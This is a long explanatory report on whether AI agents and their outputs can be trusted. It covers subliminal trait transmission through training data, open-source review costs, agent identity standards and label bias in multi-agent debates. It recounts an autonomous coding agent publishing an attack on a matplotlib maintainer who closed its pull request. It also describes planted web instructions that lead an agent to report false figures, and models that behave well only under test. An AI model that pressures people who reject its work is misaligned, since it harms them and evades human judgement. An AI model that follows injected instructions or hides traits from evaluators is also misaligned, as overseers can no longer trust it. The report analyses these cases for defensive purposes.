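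When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text, sharing a base model was also a weaker predictor of how much of the teacher's preference the student picked up. Tang and colleagues tested 30 pairs of different models this way, and in 13 of them the teacher passed on more of its preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did.

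### When an output's origin matters

All the evidence on subliminal learning concerns outputs used to train another model. Reading a credit report once doesn't change the purchasing agent's weights, and there is no evidence that the agent would pick up a preference hidden in the report, so it should check whether the 98% delivery figure is right. If it receives a patch, knowing the author can help it decide how carefully to test the code, but testing or reading the code could still find a fault.

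Suppose instead that the manufacturer fine-tunes its purchasing agent on 10,000 old reports from the credit-data firm's agent, which the firm had instructed to favour a certain supplier. Both agents use the same base model. Even if the manufacturer removed every report that mentioned the supplier and confirmed every figure in the rest, its agent might still pick up the preference. This example goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments mostly tested simple preferences, such as favourite animals, and broadly harmful behaviour. But if business preferences spread in the same way, checking the reports would not protect the manufacturer.

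The manufacturer would need to know which base model wrote the reports and how the firm had instructed or trained it. It could not learn either of these from the firm's good reputation or a valid signature. Once the manufacturer knew which agent had written the reports, it could ask to test that agent directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest.

The history may have to cover several earlier models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models in which each learned from the one before. If a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly further down the chain. The firm's agent might therefore have acquired its preference from an earlier model that the firm knew nothing about.

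The training history also has to include models that judged the work. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own writing, and another model scored each attempt. The student picked up the judge's hidden trait through the scores alone. A record of who wrote the training text would have listed only the student.

Someone who prefers to judge outputs could ignore the purchasing agent's history and test it after training, for example by asking it to choose between similar suppliers. This could reveal a preference that the manufacturer thought to test for, but questions about bearings would not reveal a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues also warn that some misaligned models may behave well only during tests. Their *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore suggests that safety evaluations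 may need to examine where models and their training data came from.

If the manufacturer knew which model wrote the reports, it could also take the simple precaution of building its purchasing agent on a different base model. In the experiments with number lists, using a different base model removed most of the effect.

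## When checking costs more than producing

Someone has to do every check, and an AI agent can now write a patch faster than a person can review it. The problem is acute for the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because anyone can read their code and propose changes. In February 2026, one of them turned down an agent's patch, and the agent published an attack on him.

### The matplotlib pull request

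Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain it, found a small way to make it faster. He wrote a public description of the problem, with a proposed solution and timing measurements, instead of changing the code himself. The maintainers labelled it a "good first issue", their label for tasks meant for newcomers to the project.

Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026*, an entry on a programmer's blog, that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun then submitted a solution as pull request 31132, a proposed change to the project's code. The code was clearly AI-generated, and the account seemed to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets agents work with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post about his "gatekeeping" and added: "Judge the code, not the coder.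 Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The post was about 1,100 words long. In his own series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh reports in a later post that the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and then mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published,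 but kept the agent running for six days afterwards. Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a person was posing as an AI.

The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged anyone's version. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for that reason. But he closed the request before the maintainers had reached that conclusion. To reject the code on its merits, they would first have had to assess it.

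### Reasons that have nothing to do with trust

Shambaugh wrote in the pull request's discussion that speed was only one of the project's goals, alongside review burden, trust, communication and community health. Several of these would count against an agent's patch even if it were flawless.

The clearest example is training. Shambaugh had already spent longer describing the speed-up than it would have taken him to make the change, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. If an agent solves the problem, a beginner can no longer learn by solving it. The scientific library silx has a similar rule in its *Policy on generative AI*, which forbids AI on easy issues because their value is "for a human to learn by doing".

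Even a maintainer who expects an agent's code to be good might not have time to confirm it. Agents produce code quickly and in any quantity, while a few volunteers review it by hand. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

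Trust matters mainly because someone has to understand the code and answer for it. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deployed an agent is responsible for its conduct, but he did not know who that was. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* makes contributors responsible for what they submit and requires them to understand any AI output they use. It bars outside agents from opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting.

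Other projects have similarly mixed motives. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles (2026) studied the reasons behind open-source AI policies and found that projects want to address legal and quality concerns, but also to protect maintainers' attention, accountability, meaningful conversations during review, and newcomers' chances to learn. So a ban on agents is weak evidence that maintainers think agents write bad code.

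### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a good patch is worth €100 to a project, and each review takes €10 of a maintainer's time. The maintainer can't tell whether a patch is good without reviewing it, and a patch that nobody reviews is worth nothing. On average, a review pays for itself if:

chance that the patch is good × value of a good patch > cost of the review

If a good patch is worth €100 and a review costs €10, reviewing a patch from an unknown contributor gains €20 on average when 30% of such patches are good, and loses €5 when only 5% are. It breaks even at 10%.

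If 5% of patches are good, a batch of 1,000 contains 50 good ones, and some may be excellent. Reviewing the whole batch would cost €10,000 and yield €5,000. The maintainer would gladly review only the 50 good ones, but can't identify them without reviewing the rest. Asking the maintainer to judge a patch by its code means asking them to spend the €10 they are trying to save.

Looking up who submitted a patch, by contrast, takes almost no effort. If 30% of patches from established contributors are good and only 5% of those from new accounts are, the maintainer does best to review the patches from established contributors and close the rest unread. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument that good evidence makes a speaker's authority redundant, which applies only once the listener has examined the evidence.

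The break-even point depends heavily on how much a good submission is worth. For a spelling correction worth €15, two in three submissions have to be good. For a report of a security flaw worth €5,000, one in 500 is enough. Reviewers' mistakes raise the break-even point. If reviewers let through one in ten bad patches and each of those costs €100 to repair, the break-even point for the original €100 patch rises from 10% to about 18%.

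### What good newcomers lose

A newcomer whose patches are good 90% of the time would earn the project €80 per review. A maintainer who closes every patch from new accounts gives up that gain and leaves her, like the new credit-data firm, with no way to build a record.

Considering each patch separately also understates the value of a first review. Suppose that one new account in 20 belongs to someone whose patches are always good, and the other 19 never send a good one. Reviewing a first patch still loses €5 on average. But if each good contributor goes on to send ten more patches, worth €90 each after the cost of review, the first review leads to another €45 on average (5% of €900), for a net gain of €40. Even two further patches from each good contributor would make the first review worthwhile.

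A maintainer therefore has good reason to spend time on newcomers who might stay. By one count that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors made up nearly half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.73% of the changes. Shambaugh thought mentoring was wasted on "ephemeral AI agents". But an agent that kept its account, remembered feedback and sent better patches each month could also make a first review worthwhile, so this is a reason to favour contributors who stay, whether or not they are human.

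Newcomers can also make their work easier to review. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review and found that they did not treat AI authorship as a reason in itself to reject a pull request. Reviewers wanted a limited change, an explanation of why it suits the project, evidence that it works, prompt answers to questions, and someone to maintain the code later. For newcomers, taking part in the current review mattered more than the reputation on their profile. If a clear explanation cut the cost of review from €10 to €4, even a batch in which 5% of patches were good would be worth reviewing. However, these are reviewers' own descriptions of how they decide, and they may behave differently when they have 40 requests waiting.

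### New rules in 2026

Few projects have banned AI outright. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies, mostly from very popular GitHub projects.

| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-assisted code | 83.3% |
| Forbids it | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
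| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

These policies are very new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules, 84 date from 2026, and projects have already revised about half of the 92.

Some projects sort contributors more openly. The type checker Mypy closes pull requests from new contributors if a language model wrote most of the code with little human input. After a wave of AI spam, PocketBase let only existing collaborators open pull requests, though others could still open an issue linking to their code. The terminal program Ghostty bans people who submit bad AI-generated work and puts them on a public list that other projects can consult.

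Willison's *7th February 2026* describes Vouch, a system Mitchell Hashimoto built to let any project sort contributors this way. A newcomer doesn't need a record, but can't contribute until someone the project trusts vouches for them. The project can also "denounce" people to block them. Hashimoto argues that the effort of writing a plausible patch used to keep most bad contributors out, and that AI has removed this barrier.

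Disclosure rules let maintainers decide how closely to review a contribution, but only if contributors are honest. Someone who expects a project to reject AI-assisted work has an incentive to hide their use of AI.

There is little evidence yet on how well such rules work. Rahman and colleagues cite one study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review, but projects that write policies may differ from others in many ways. Hora and colleagues note that nobody has established how bans and restrictions affect legitimate contributors.

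*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives better figures on the flood of contributions. The study fitted a statistical model to activity in 294 widely used projects in 2023 and 2024, then compared its projection for 2025 with what happened. Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that they merged was 18% lower than expected, which works out to a fall from roughly 50% to 40%.

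The study had no comparison group and did not identify which pull requests involved AI, so other changes in 2025 may explain part of the fall. Maintainers may also have become more suspicious of strangers and rejected good work. Still, a merge rate of around 40% is well above the 10% break-even point in the invented example. If a merge is a fair sign of a good patch, the typical project in this sample would lose out by ignoring unknown contributors. But some projects could be doing much worse than the average, and many one-time contributions are small fixes worth little more than the time it takes to review them.

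### The curl bug bounty

The widely used data-transfer tool curl was in a much worse position. From April 2019 it offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI output and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. According to the website CoClaw, each report typically took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each. At those rates, curl's volunteers spent between 30 and 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability.

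The bounty also made weak reports worth sending. CoClaw reports total payouts of over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. At that rate, a report with a 5% chance of success was worth more than $50 to its sender, who might have spent only a few minutes generating it.

Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of January 2026. By April the situation had reversed, as he reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, and almost all were written with AI.

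Stenberg doesn't credit this apparent success to closing the bounty. When someone asked what curl had changed, he replied, under the name bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers from more than two dozen other projects told him they had seen the same trend, which fits his explanation, although the poll was informal.

If curl had started rejecting every AI-assisted report in 2025, by April 2026 it would have been rejecting nearly all of its good reports. A rule that sorts reports by source needs regular testing, for example by reviewing a random sample of what it would reject, because otherwise the project won't see evidence that the source has improved.

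Better reports haven't reduced the workload, either. Stenberg complains that they now run to hundreds of lines, and he expects maintainers to become even more overloaded. Once a project gets more worthwhile reports than its maintainers have time to review, reviewing one delays the others, which raises the break-even point.

### Deposits, limits and automatic checks

Projects can also protect reviewers' time without asking who sent the work. One option is a deposit that the project returns if the patch is good. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog suggested something harsher, charging each agent $100 in Bitcoin per submission. (Another wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from somebody.)

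With a €10 deposit, even the batch with 5% good patches is worth reviewing. The average review brings in €5 and costs €10, but the project also keeps an average of €9.50 in forfeited deposits, so it gains €4.50. The deposit also discourages people from sending bad patches. Suppose a merged patch is worth €20 to its author. Someone with a 5% chance of success would lose €8.50 on average and stay away, while the newcomer who is right 90% of the time would gain €17. The newcomer doesn't need a track record, since she is betting on her own knowledge of the work.

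Deposits are less likely to deter people who have more to gain. Practitioners quoted by Afroz and colleagues describe contributors who collect merged patches for their CVs, and others who build realistic profiles to prepare attacks on software that many companies use. If a merged patch is worth €1,000 to someone, a 5% chance of success justifies risking €10. Honest beginners also lose their deposits when they make mistakes, and €10 is a lot of money for some of them.

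Limiting the number of submissions is gentler. Hora and colleagues quote one project that allows no more than three open pull requests at a time, especially for new contributors, and Matplotlib asks newcomers to finish their first before opening another. This restricts how much time one account can waste and gives its owner a reason to send their best work. But someone who can create a hundred accounts can have three hundred requests open, so a limit on each account still depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

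Tightening automated tests was the most popular option among the 229 practitioners whom Afroz and colleagues surveyed. About 73% said they were likely to do it, compared with 63% for requiring disclosure, 48% for using AI reviewers as a first filter, and 39% for relying on verified identity or endorsement by trusted members.

But the filter has to be fairly good. Suppose it costs almost nothing and passes 95% of good patches and 50% of bad ones, like the weak check in the purchasing agent's example. In a batch of 1,000 patches, 50 of them good, about 48 good and 475 bad patches get through. Only 9% of the patches that reach the maintainer are good, so the average review still loses money. If the filter passed only 20% of bad patches, about 20% of those reaching the maintainer would be good, and the average review would gain €10.

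If a filter passed 40% of bad patches, close to the estimates for SWE-bench's tests, about 11% of the patches that reached the maintainer would be good, barely above break-even. A cheap AI reviewer could catch more bad patches if it focused on the right submissions (the section on agents in teams discusses whether language models choose sensibly when to check). Projects can also ask contributors to supply the evidence. One of the policy changes that Hora and colleagues found requires proof that AI-assisted pull requests work, and another project summed up its revision as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission".

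## Whether an agent's identity can be established and what it predicts

A limit of three open pull requests per contributor works only if a project can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. Similarly, a track record helps predict future work only if the project can tell that the past work came from the same source, and if that source still behaves as it did before.

### What keys and credentials prove

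AI agents typically identify themselves with an *API key*, a secret string of characters that a service issues to a customer. The agent sends the key with each request, and the service looks it up. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* points out that this proves only that the sender has the key, so anyone who steals it can pass as the agent.

A digital signature is safer because the secret never leaves its owner. The credit-data firm's agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The purchasing agent sends it a random number, the firm's agent signs the number with the private key, and the purchasing agent checks the signature with the public key. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next random number will be different. But the signature doesn't show who owns the private key.

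A *decentralised identifier* (DID) gives the owner of a key a lasting name. Ramil and colleagues explain that the owner creates it from a public key, without a central registry, and that it leads to a document listing the owner's public keys and contact points. If last month's report and today's were signed under the same DID, whoever controls that DID sent both. That could be a credit-data firm or a fraudster, and either could create many more DIDs.

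A *verifiable credential* can fill this gap. An issuer, such as a business register, signs a claim that a certain DID belongs to the credit-data firm. The purchasing agent checks the issuer's signature and asks the sender to prove that it controls the DID. The signature shows that the issuer made the claim and that nobody has altered it, but the claim is only as reliable as the issuer.

Cloud services also use SPIFFE, a standard that gives running software its own credentials. According to Ramil and colleagues, it identifies the running machine or container (a packaged program), but not the model weights.

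| Method | What it proves | Level of identity it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender has the secret string | Usually the operator's account, or one configuration if each agent has its own key |
| DID with a signature | The sender controls the identifier | None by itself, since the owner chooses what the identifier stands for |
| Verifiable credential | A certain issuer made a claim about the identifier's owner | Any of the four, on the issuer's word |
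| SPIFFE credential | Certain software is running in a known place | The instance |

None of these methods directly tests which model is running. A credential can include a *hash* of the model, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. But the hash only identifies the file it was computed from, which may not be the file that produced today's report. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for this reason, because an attacker who took over the issuer could certify a swapped model and the scheme would not test the model in operation. They propose also comparing the agent's behaviour with what its declared model should do. They prove that this would expose a swap, given certain assumptions about how recognisable each model's behaviour is.

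### Claims that nobody checks

Many agents that visit websites don't even use an API key. They send a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the visiting software and that anyone can copy. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, reports that 80% of AI agents rely on this string instead of a method that is hard to fake.

DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* also describes a test of whether websites verify an agent's identity. The company sent requests to 698,214 sites under the name of the agent that fetches web pages for ChatGPT users. About 80% of the sites allowed the requests, and 17.8% blocked them. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses its real agent uses, so the sites could have detected the false name.

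DataDome's conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an impostor goes too far, because a site that lets anyone read its public pages has no reason to check who is reading them. A better test would compare how sites treat the fake ChatGPT agent and a bot that claims no famous name, or have the fake agent attempt something that requires trust, such as placing an order.

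The company's own cases are better evidence that false names cause trouble. An apparent surge of visitors from ChatGPT turned out to be scrapers, programs that copy websites' content. They made 22 requests per second, and one went through 109 product pages in five seconds. A retailer that mistook them for customers could have badly misjudged which products people wanted.

Inside organisations, checks are often weak too. Gravitee, a software vendor, surveyed more than 1,600 technical leaders and found that 46% still authenticate agents with shared API keys, according to Biometric Update. This is probably the 45.6% figure that Otsuka and colleagues cite, rounded up, rather than separate evidence. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey conducted with another vendor, Strata, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys, which stay the same until someone replaces them. Only 28% could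 reliably trace agents' actions to a human or a system everywhere they used agents. Companies that sell identity and security products benefit from alarming figures, so these figures need independent confirmation.

### Attributing text to agents

Even a well-authenticated agent loses its credentials when someone copies its words into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to put the evidence in the words themselves. They call it *implicit execution tracing*, and it works as follows:

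1. Each agent gets a secret key, and a trusted auditor keeps a list of all the keys.
2. A language model writes by scoring every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then picking one, usually one with a high score. The agent's key and the preceding text determine which tokens get a slightly higher score than usual.
3. The auditor later goes through the finished text with each key in turn and measures how well the chosen tokens match the ones that key favours.
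4. The auditor averages the results over 64 tokens at a time and attributes each stretch of text to the agent whose key fits best.

Suppose, to simplify, that each key favours half of all tokens, and that an agent chooses the tokens its key favours 65% of the time instead of 50%. In a passage of 64 tokens, the writer's own key would match about 42 tokens and any other key about 32. A wrong key's count typically varies by about four by chance, so a wrong key will sometimes look right. In a passage of 256 tokens, the averages are 166 and 128, and a wrong key's count typically varies by only about eight. Long passages are therefore much easier to attribute than short ones.

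Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations between four to six agents. All the agents used the same small Llama model, so an auditor could not have told them apart by model. The method attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to divide up the text, it got 19–32% right. A statistical method that used only each agent's typical writing got 73–77% right. The hidden signal therefore improved accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points over writing style alone.

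They also used tracing to find which agent had caused a team to fail. When an ordinary log included the agents' names, one method of assigning blame picked the right agent 54% of the time. Its accuracy was 4% without the names and 24% when tracing restored them.

The signal remains detectable after some editing. Translating the text into French and back reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, while translating it into Chinese and back reduced it by more than 5. In these tests the auditor already knew where each agent's contribution began and ended, which made the task easier.

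A more serious limit is that every agent has to cooperate by adding its signal. Nian and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could remove a signal or forge another agent's. For now, the method suits a company that wants to know which of its own agents made an honest mistake. The signal also shows which agent wrote a sentence, not where the information in it came from. If the credit-data firm's agent takes the 98% delivery rate from a brochure and puts it in its own sentence, that sentence carries the agent's signal.

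### Standards at the end of 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how organisations should identify agents. In NIST's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

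In October NIST followed up with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and the agent should not be able to alter the log of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. The project meant to demonstrate them was still at the planning stage in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

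The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is developing a specification called KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System"), which the identity company Vouched donated in March. It uses DIDs and verifiable credentials to show which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance. The lowest accepts existing login systems, while the second requires full checks of DIDs. A claim to follow KYA-OS could therefore mean little more than an ordinary login, so a recipient would need to know the agent's level.

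The International Telecommunication Union's new focus group has scheduled its second meeting for January 2027, and its planned outputs include benchmarks for agents' security, according to IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026).

### What an agent's name refers to

Even if these efforts succeed, people will have to decide what an agent's name stands for. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and sends out cheap Qwen agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something called "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections.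 Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator might want. *Thin* identity connects an action to a responsible human. *Thick* identity groups AI systems into units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. They illustrate thick identity with a pair of twins. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one.

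They are concerned with legal liability, but track records raise the same difficulty. Good work by one of the seventeen copies is evidence about the others if they all behave alike, but if each copy's behavior depends heavily on its own task and memory, a shared record could hide one that behaves badly. A copy may inherit only the model's weights, or it may also inherit the instructions or the whole conversation so far. Someone may also replace an agent's parts one at a time until nothing of the original remains.

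In Berti-Equille's experiment, the model's name was a good predictor of accuracy on exam questions. But the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had instructions not to back down, and a record of other agents on the same model might not have helped predict its behavior.

Arbel and colleagues propose a way to avoid having to find the right boundaries in advance: "A-corps", companies that AI systems run and identified people own. An A-corp could hold property and be sued, and each of its official acts would need its digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because others might waste the company's money. A-corps that chose badly would tend to fail. The survivors' records might then predict their conduct, much as an ordinary firm's record does even when its staff changes.

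This argument is theoretical and relies on competition to remove badly run companies. That could take a long time, and it wouldn't help a purchasing agent that had to deal with a new A-corp tomorrow.

### Different models behind one name

Operators often rent a model from a provider instead of running it themselves. The provider can update the model, compress it to save money, or substitute a cheaper one, all under the same name.

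In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) developed a way to detect when a provider has changed a model. They sent the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and collected several answers to each. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so a single difference doesn't prove that the model has changed. But if the provider's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the trusted copy's, the provider is probably running a different model.

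In a test of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Two services with the same model name may therefore not behave the same way. The differences don't prove that the eleven providers cheated their customers, since compression or different software settings can also change the answers. The test requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can't get if the developer keeps the weights secret.

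Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a substituted model is hard to detect from text alone when it is very similar to the advertised one or when the provider uses it for only some requests. If a provider diverted one request in ten, an audit of 50 answers would contain only about five from the substitute. A provider might also recognise the audit and run the advertised model until it ends. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each token works better, but providers often don't reveal them. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that could certify which model ran.

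A purchasing agent doesn't always need to know which model it is dealing with. It could regularly ask the credit-data firm about a few suppliers whose figures it has already verified. If the firm's answers became less accurate, the agent would have a reason to give less weight to the firm's past record, whatever the cause.

### Genuine agents under hostile control

An agent can also turn harmful while its operator and model stay the same. DataDome reports that attackers used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary website input. A site that checked where the request came from would have correctly identified ChatGPT and might have let the attack through.

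Planted instructions create the same problem. The credit-data firm's agent might read a supplier's web page with hidden instructions to report a delivery rate of 98%. The agent's signature on the report would be genuine. If it had previously sent 1,000 accurate reports, none of which involved a hostile page, the beta formula would give it a score of 99.9%, but that score would be almost no evidence of how it handles planted instructions.

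NIST's principles address part of this by separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. If a planted instruction tells the purchasing agent, whose limit is €50,000, to spend €400,000, a separate system refuses the payment. This works for actions that need permission, but it wouldn't stop the credit-data firm's agent from sending the false delivery rate, because that agent is allowed to send reports.

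### One operator with many names

A single source can also appear under several names. Suppose half of all suppliers are safe, and three agents that are each right 90% of the time all say that a certain supplier is safe. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that the supplier is safe is 99.9%. If one operator runs all three and sends the same answer under each name, the chance is only 90%.

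The computer scientist John Douceur named this kind of deception in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He considered networks with no central authority, where strangers have to show that they are distinct. One approach is to make each participant solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But someone with as much power as 50 of the weakest participants can pass as 50 people. The network also has to test everyone at the same time, because otherwise one computer can pass the tests one after another under different names.

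Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop an attacker from adding many false identities. If any three members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

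Decentralised identifiers don't prevent such attacks, because every false agent can have a valid one. Ramil and colleagues propose tying each agent to a responsible human. A recipient could then count humans instead of agents, but would need someone it trusted to establish who those humans were. That brings back some of the central authority that decentralised identifiers avoid.

### The xz backdoor

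People have already combined false names with a carefully built record. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending patches to the project. The next year, other accounts with little history, probably run by the same attackers, complained that the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 the account was publishing new versions of the software.

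In February 2024 it published a version with a backdoor. Anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on affected computers through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Reading the public source code would not have revealed the backdoor. The attackers had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the release package but not in the project's public code.

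Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March after he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux systems.

Jia Tan's record was no protection because useful patches were part of the plan. Suppose 2% of a project's established contributors are patient attackers, who send only good patches until they have the access they want. An honest contributor and an attacker might both send 500 good patches, so this record doesn't reduce the 2% risk. The beta formula would put the chance that the next patch is good at 99.8%, because it assumes that the next patch will be like the previous ones. Good results are better evidence if an attacker would have gained by cheating at the time.

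The name was probably false, but it was still useful after the discovery because developers could look through everything the account had contributed. This included a change to another project, libarchive, which its maintainers then reversed.

The xz attackers spent more than two years building one contributor's record. An operator with AI agents might build hundreds of such records at once, and a project could not recognise the fake contributors by the quality of their patches. The project could still limit what one contributor can do alone, for example by having a second maintainer build each release from the public code and compare the results. This check would probably have exposed the extra script in the xz release, unless the attackers also ran the second maintainer's account.

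## How labels about the source distort language models' judgement

The developers who searched for Jia Tan's other contributions already knew that the account was hostile. A language model that reads a report usually has much less information about its source. The label may show only whether a person or another agent wrote the report, not how often that source is right. A *label effect* is a change in the model's verdict on the same text caused by such a label.

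### Debates between copies of one model

In a *multi-agent debate*, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether models in such debates weigh an argument differently depending on who made it.

The main set-up used five agents, all copies of one model. Each agent answered a question on its own, then received a prompt with two answers and their reasoning, one introduced as its own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. Each agent then answered again, and the team's final answer was whatever most of the five chose.

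One question was about a baby who still had diarrhoea after a bowel infection. An agent correctly blamed a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer chose fructose intolerance, although the peer's own reasoning pointed to milk sugar. The first agent reviewed the symptoms and reached the right answer again, but then switched to fructose intolerance, deferring to its peer's opinion. When the two answers had no labels, it chose the right one.

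Choi and colleagues measured this behaviour with two numbers, both based only on cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed:

- **Conformity** is the share of cases in which the agent switched to its peer's earlier answer.
- **Obstinacy** is the share in which it repeated its own.

The two can add up to less than 100%, because agents sometimes switch to a third answer.

High conformity isn't always a fault, since the peer's answer may be more plausible. To separate the two explanations, Choi and colleagues modelled an agent as having a number of points of belief in each possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of all the points. When it reads the two earlier answers, it adds some points to each. This gives:

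conformity − obstinacy = (b_peer − b_own) / T + (w_peer − w_own) / T

Here b is the number of points an answer had before the agent read the prompt, w is the number it gained, and T is the total afterwards. The first term reflects what the agent already believed, and the second is the identity bias.

Suppose an agent starts with 6 points on its own answer, 3 on its peer's and 1 on the remaining answers. It then adds 1 point to its own answer and 5 to its peer's, which brings the total to 16. The peer's answer now leads 8 to 7, although the agent began with twice as much belief in its own. The belief term is −3/16 and the identity term is +4/16. If the agent had added 3 points to each, its own answer would still lead 9 to 6.

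Removing the labels and showing the two answers in random order eliminates the identity term, since the agent then has no basis for scoring one higher because of who wrote it. With copies of one model, the belief term should also average zero, because each copy is equally likely to have given the more plausible answer.

The largest effect came from Qwen-32B, an open model, on medical questions from the exam collection MMLU.

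| Prompt | Switched to the peer's answer | Kept its own answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 80.0% | 19.2% | 0.608 |
| Without labels | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.024 |

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. Labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations, and by 0.2 or more in 11. The other two showed self-preference, and both involved the small model Mistral-7B. The bias grew in a second round of debate.

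Removing the labels didn't always close the gap. For Llama-8B on the medical questions, the gap reversed, from 0.151 in the peer's favour to 0.157 in the agent's own. Nothing in the unlabelled prompt distinguished the agent's answer from one by an identical copy of the agent, so a gap of this size may be due to chance or some detail of the set-up. So each of the smaller effects among the 20 is weak evidence on its own.

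Without labels, Qwen-32B was 64% less likely to give up a right answer for its peer's wrong one on the medical questions, but only 15% less likely to give up a wrong answer for a right one. Yet final accuracy barely changed in the three models that Choi and colleagues compared. They proved that their mathematical model gives no reason to expect an improvement, because a copy's answer is another sample of the same beliefs. On average, it moves the agent neither towards the truth nor away from it, however much weight the agent gives it. The real agents seem to have moved slightly towards the truth, but a majority vote of five probably hid many of the individual changes of mind.

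### When agents differ in skill

Removing the "self" and "peer" labels from these debates loses no useful information. The debaters are copies of one model and equally accurate, so an agent has no reason to favour either answer because of who gave it.

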